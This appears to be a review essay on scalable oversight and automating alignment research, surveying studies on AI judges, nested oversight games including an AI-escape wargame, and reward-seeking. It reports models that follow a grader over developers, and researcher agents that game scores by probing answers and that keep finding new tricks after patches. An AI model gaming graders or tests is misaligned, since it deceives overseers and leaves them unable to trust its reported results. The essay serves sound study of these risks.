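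Judges had much more trouble catching the mistakes of strong models than those of weak ones. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared solvers only on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so problem difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference. Their examples suggest that strong models' mistakes are also harder to spot because these models tend to reason consistently from an early mistake, which makes the whole solution look sound, while weak models often contradict themselves.

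On problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems were also steadily better at judging solutions. But on hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing a small judge with the much larger GPT-4o made little difference when the solutions came from a strong model.

One likely reason is that judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. A judge that works this way can recognise a correct answer only if it could have produced one, so it benefits little even if evaluation is easier than generation. This is a problem for Leike's claim when AI systems judge alone, but people might, for instance, ask the same systems for specific flaws and check them.

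The results support Wentworth's expectation that AI judges get worse when they evaluate more capable systems. They do not show how often different judges miss the same error, since Zhou and colleagues measured each judge separately. Every problem had a known answer, so the researchers could see each time a judge was wrong. Developers can test their judges the same way on any task with known answers, so an AI judge's failures don't always go unnoticed. But developers want to use the judges on tasks without known answers, where this check isn't possible. The models in the study are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current systems.

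### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how well a whole chain would work. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent:

- In Mafia, a group of villagers has to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Debate, a judge has to pick the correct side after hearing two debaters.
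- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story.

The researchers measured how skill in each role rose with a model's general ability, as rated on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed when the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer. On the usual rating scale, a 400-point gap means the stronger side wins about ten times in eleven. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

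These figures come from a model of nested oversight. An overseer supervises a somewhat stronger system, which supervises the next one, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are easier, but using more of them adds more chances to fail.

For example, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability, and both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general ability. If the overseer oversees a system 400 points above it in general ability in one step, it succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, it succeeds 76% of the time at each step and 58% of the time overall. With four steps of 100 points, it succeeds 85% of the time at each step but 52% of the time overall, so in this case adding steps helps only up to a point.

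Results differed between games, which supports the commenters who thought people could arrange a contest to their advantage. In Debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than auditors did, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced code that worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool the auditor.

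The low success rates are weaker evidence for Wentworth's claim that AI oversight is brittle, because Engels and colleagues assumed that a single failed step ruins the whole chain. If developers could notice a failed step and repeat it, the chain would succeed more often than the calculation suggests. Wentworth and his critics disagree about whether developers could notice such failures.

### Training against a grader

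A system that learns from a judge's verdicts might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the judge to reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the judge rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its developers. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A model that follows its developers should keep the promise when the leaders prefer honesty, whatever the grader rewards.

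The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the documents grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

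Other tests gave similar results. Across 14 coding evaluations, the o3 versions increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. Their behaviour changed much less when the choice was between two parties other than the grader. The researchers also tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat for reward. On average, changing the grader's apparent preferences shifted this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

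This is the strongest evidence here for Wentworth's view that failures of AI oversight differ from random hardware faults. A system that seeks the grader's approval will do the wrong thing whenever it expects the grader to reward that, so the grader's mistakes matter more than their frequency suggests. A second grader with the same blind spot would reward the same behaviour. More varied training may not solve this either, because a system that correctly predicts the grader's judgments can score as well as one that does what its developers intend.

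But the experiment also shows that researchers can sometimes detect this kind of failure when ordinary scores hide it. Højmark and colleagues did this without a better grader. They needed a situation in which the grader's criteria differed from what the developers wanted, and a way to change what the model believed about both. A test like this can show developers that a system is following its grader, even on tasks where they can't tell whether the grader is right.

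## Whether people can judge AI-written alignment research

Leike wants AI systems to do most alignment research, a field with no known answers to check results against. He plans to build a system about as good at alignment research as human experts, have it produce the work, and have people judge the results with AI help. The system would first align a somewhat better successor, which would then take on harder problems. People would have to recognise good research on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without having to work out how to do it themselves, so the plan depends on evaluation being easier than generation in this field.

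In a 2023 podcast interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. Some are engineering tasks, such as writing and running the code for an experiment, and others are decisions about what to investigate next. Leike held that alignment research is "fundamentally easier to evaluate" than to do, though evaluating it is still not easy. He also said that experts disagree about which directions are promising, and that if researchers labelled examples of good work, the labels might be wrong.

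Leike's main argument that alignment research is easier to judge than to produce comes from *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. If judging it were no easier, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find a solution alone. So anyone who hopes that human researchers will solve alignment already assumes that people can recognise a solution.

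Leike's argument is a good one against rejecting AI-written research on principle, but people have an advantage when they judge each other's work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, while with an AI system they may have only the work itself. Leike's argument also doesn't rule out that people are bad at judging both human-written and AI-written research. Carlsmith wrote in the same essay that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

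### The ignorant client

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that the task is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI system would be in the client's position, because they would not know what to ask for and could not tell an expert from someone who was confused or hiding problems.

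In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer. Nobody notices that this prediction has no particular connection to whether the plan is good. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler than this. Trial and error can't correct them, because the people involved don't know anything has gone wrong.

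Leike told Filan about a preliminary experiment in which his team gave an AI assistant to people who couldn't program and asked them to find problems in code. The participants "didn't even know how to ask the right questions", and Leike concluded that evaluators need some knowledge of the subject.

But people often outsource work they couldn't do themselves, such as surgery or electrical work, and it usually goes well. A reviewer of Wentworth's post argued that this is because understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer added, a correct solution to alignment would be no more convincing than a wrong one.

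But ordinary clients don't depend only on their own understanding. They can see whether the lights come on and have a second electrician inspect the wiring, and a bad surgeon can lose their licence. The reviewer thought outsourcing alignment research could work for an organisation that moved one step at a time and had strong protection against deception. Nobody yet knows how to build that protection. A reckless company that asked its AI system for a plan might get a reckless one.

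The judges in Leike's plan would be alignment researchers, who know far more than the client in the sketch. Wentworth answers that knowing how to align today's models is not the same as knowing how to align much smarter ones. He does think partial understanding helps, and he advised people who hope to outsource alignment research to learn more about the hard parts first. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who supports automating alignment research, gave similar advice in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He wrote that researchers who don't work on the hard parts themselves can't give an automated researcher feedback on how well it is doing.

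### Empirical and conceptual research

How much the judges need to understand depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith divided research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, a clear measurement shows whether something improved. Normal science, such as biology, also requires people to interpret experiments and choose new ones, but they can test an interpretation by checking what it predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

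Much alignment research is normal science in this sense. A team might train a model, look for signs of deception, propose an explanation and test it with another experiment. Carlsmith thinks people judge such work fairly well. He worries more about the conceptual part, which includes describing new threats, designing methods that nobody can test yet, and combining evidence into a case that a system is safe. His examples of conceptual research include the 2018 paper that proposed recursive reward modeling.

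Carlsmith suggested automating the empirical part first and using it to improve evaluation of the rest. Thousands of automated experiments could show which forms of AI assistance help people judge difficult work, or how well a model's good behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. He was cautiously optimistic that building a human-level alignment researcher would not require major conceptual advances. But he acknowledged that deciding whether such a system is safe is partly a conceptual problem, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

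### What Leike expects people to be able to read

Leike makes a similar distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success that experts agree on, while fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research result implies, do not. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported that Anthropic had spent much of 2025 trying to supervise hard fuzzy tasks, with little progress. His team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so their techniques had nothing to improve.

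Leike counts automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task, but he doesn't think this blocks the plan. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas. For instance, they measure how well aligned a finished model is by having one AI system try to provoke it into misbehaving and another score the conversation. Leike called this measure very imperfect but the best available.

Leike thought a human-level automated researcher was close. By January 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. He argued that people would be able to follow a human-level researcher's work because alignment research is their own field.

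The remaining fuzzy part is research taste. Leike observed that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. Those decisions may still matter a great deal. In 2022 he wrote that choosing better projects could make alignment work much more effective even without any automated engineering. He added that setting priorities was probably the part of the work he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment was in doubt.

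### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Two experiments in 2026 tested how well AI systems do alignment research when they have a metric to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI system smarter than they are.

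The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(trained model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the strong model would get 80% with correct training data, and the new method brings it to 75%, the score is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so some of that score may come from fitting their answers to the test.

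Results on new data were more mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement.

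The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answer was correct. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

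Wen and colleagues wrote that they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. This directly supports Leike's claim, at least as a claim about effort, though they reported no measurements of the time. They expect ideas to be harder to check if developers reward only the final score. Anthropic also cautioned that the problem was unusually easy to automate because it had a single objective measure of success.

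The second experiment used more measurements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so if any one benchmark did not improve, the method scored zero. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents to test whether the improvement was real.

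Chen and colleagues reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the lowest figure for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and the highest for reward hacking. All ten also improved scores on the hidden benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their results did not generalise.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues didn't treat this as a direct comparison. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating.

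In an experiment closer to Leike's plan, they also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

The study's appendix shows how much depends on the choice of measurements. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so each method passed. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, and someone who checked the methods one at a time would have missed the pattern.

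### Errors in honest research

Both experiments used a score for much of the judging. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, considered what happens when people have to do the judging. They assumed that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of their own), and argued that the research could still mislead people badly.

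They argue that, before deploying a new system, developers need a reliable estimate of the probability that it is scheming. Developers can't measure this directly, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model. Deciding how much each result matters and combining the results are both fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is often wrong, and an AI system trained on those judgements will learn the errors.

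People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues gave several reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI systems also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it, although it is easy to fix. Reviewers will also have much more research to check, and some of it may use arguments that people can't follow.

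The last problem is that separate pieces of evidence may share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagined ten papers, each giving evidence that a new system is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, such as the idea that training brings out one of many characters a model could play. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

They gave no numbers, but an example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of scheming before any tests, and ten papers each report a test that a harmless system passes 80% of the time and a scheming one 40% of the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely from a harmless system, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

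Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming system passes as often as a harmless one. A harmless system still passes all ten tests 10.7% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A scheming system passes them all 1.1% of the time, almost entirely because the theory might be wrong. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, more than ninety times the first estimate. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change it. A reviewer could check all ten papers and find no mistakes, since each is correct if the theory is.

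Bowkis and colleagues argue that recursive reward modeling does not yet solve this problem, for two reasons. First, when people split the evaluation into smaller tasks, some of those tasks still need difficult judgement. One such task might be deciding how much an experiment on a model organism (a model that researchers have deliberately made misaligned) reveals about the new system. Second, although splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

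The other reason is that someone has to combine the answers. Existing methods treat this as straightforward, but here each answer is a probability, and the probabilities depend on each other in ways people may not know. A helper could search for shared assumptions, much as Leike and his co-authors suggested in 2018 that one agent could look for gaps in a breakdown. People would still have to decide how likely each assumption is to be false. Bowkis and colleagues don't claim this is impossible, and they proposed developing new methods for it.

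### Results that nobody can safely test

In most sciences, researchers find mistakes when they build on a result and it fails. Charlie Griffin, also at the UK AI Security Institute, argued in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that alignment research may lack a safe version of this test. A company training an AI system to trade can test it with imaginary money and then with small real sums. If the system fails, the company loses some money but learns from the failure. But nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training.

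Griffin's point weakens one reason for optimism in Carlsmith's essay, that companies will have to solve similar evaluation problems to automate other kinds of work. Companies can often wait for a business result, such as profit, that eventually shows whether a fuzzy decision was good, so their solutions may not work for alignment.

How serious this problem is depends partly on how suddenly AI systems change. One commenter replied that progress had been rapid but continuous, with small gaps between models. If each system resembles the last, developers can learn from failures that do little harm. Griffin listed the suddenness of change among the disagreements that might settle the debate.

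### Replication, rubrics and filtering

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggested several ways to make up for the weaknesses of automated researchers, including having them replicate their most interesting results many times. This is a good defence against luck. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 26 of the 39 cheating attempts were reruns of the same method in the hope of a better score, which independent repetitions would expose. But replication does not help with the ten papers, because every repetition would rely on the same theory. Using different models and different human teams would help more, to the extent that they make different assumptions.

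Another suggestion is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for good work, and refine it until it is hard for AI systems to game. Rubrics make some fuzzy tasks more clearly defined and force reviewers to look for specific problems. But a rubric can't cover a problem that nobody has noticed. Even on a task with a precise score, Wen and colleagues failed to predict any of their agents' tricks and could patch only the ones they found.

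Leike also proposed letting models try many ideas and filtering the findings. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that AI systems lack research taste, since a system that can run hundreds of cheap experiments can still succeed when many of its ideas are bad. But it makes the results depend more on the filter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are good, and reviewers accept all of those along with 2% of the bad ones. They accept about 30 proposals, of which 20 are bad. Generating 10,000 proposals at the same rates would give them more good ones, but about two-thirds of the accepted proposals would still be bad. Reviewers can be stricter and lose some good proposals, as Leike has long recommended, but this works only for flaws they can recognise.

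A commenter on Leike's post argued that all these measures depend on people knowing where the fuzzy judgements are. An AI system that writes a large program for an experiment makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to report. Nobody can check them all, and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. The commenter wrote that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other.

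Leike's three suggestions all improve research before anyone relies on it, but none answers Griffin's objection because none provides a safe way to find out whether the research was right. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger proposed a partial answer, which is to make more use of model organisms. Researchers who have deliberately made a model misaligned know the right answer, so they can safely test whether their methods find it. They then have to judge whether a system that became misaligned by accident would behave the same way.
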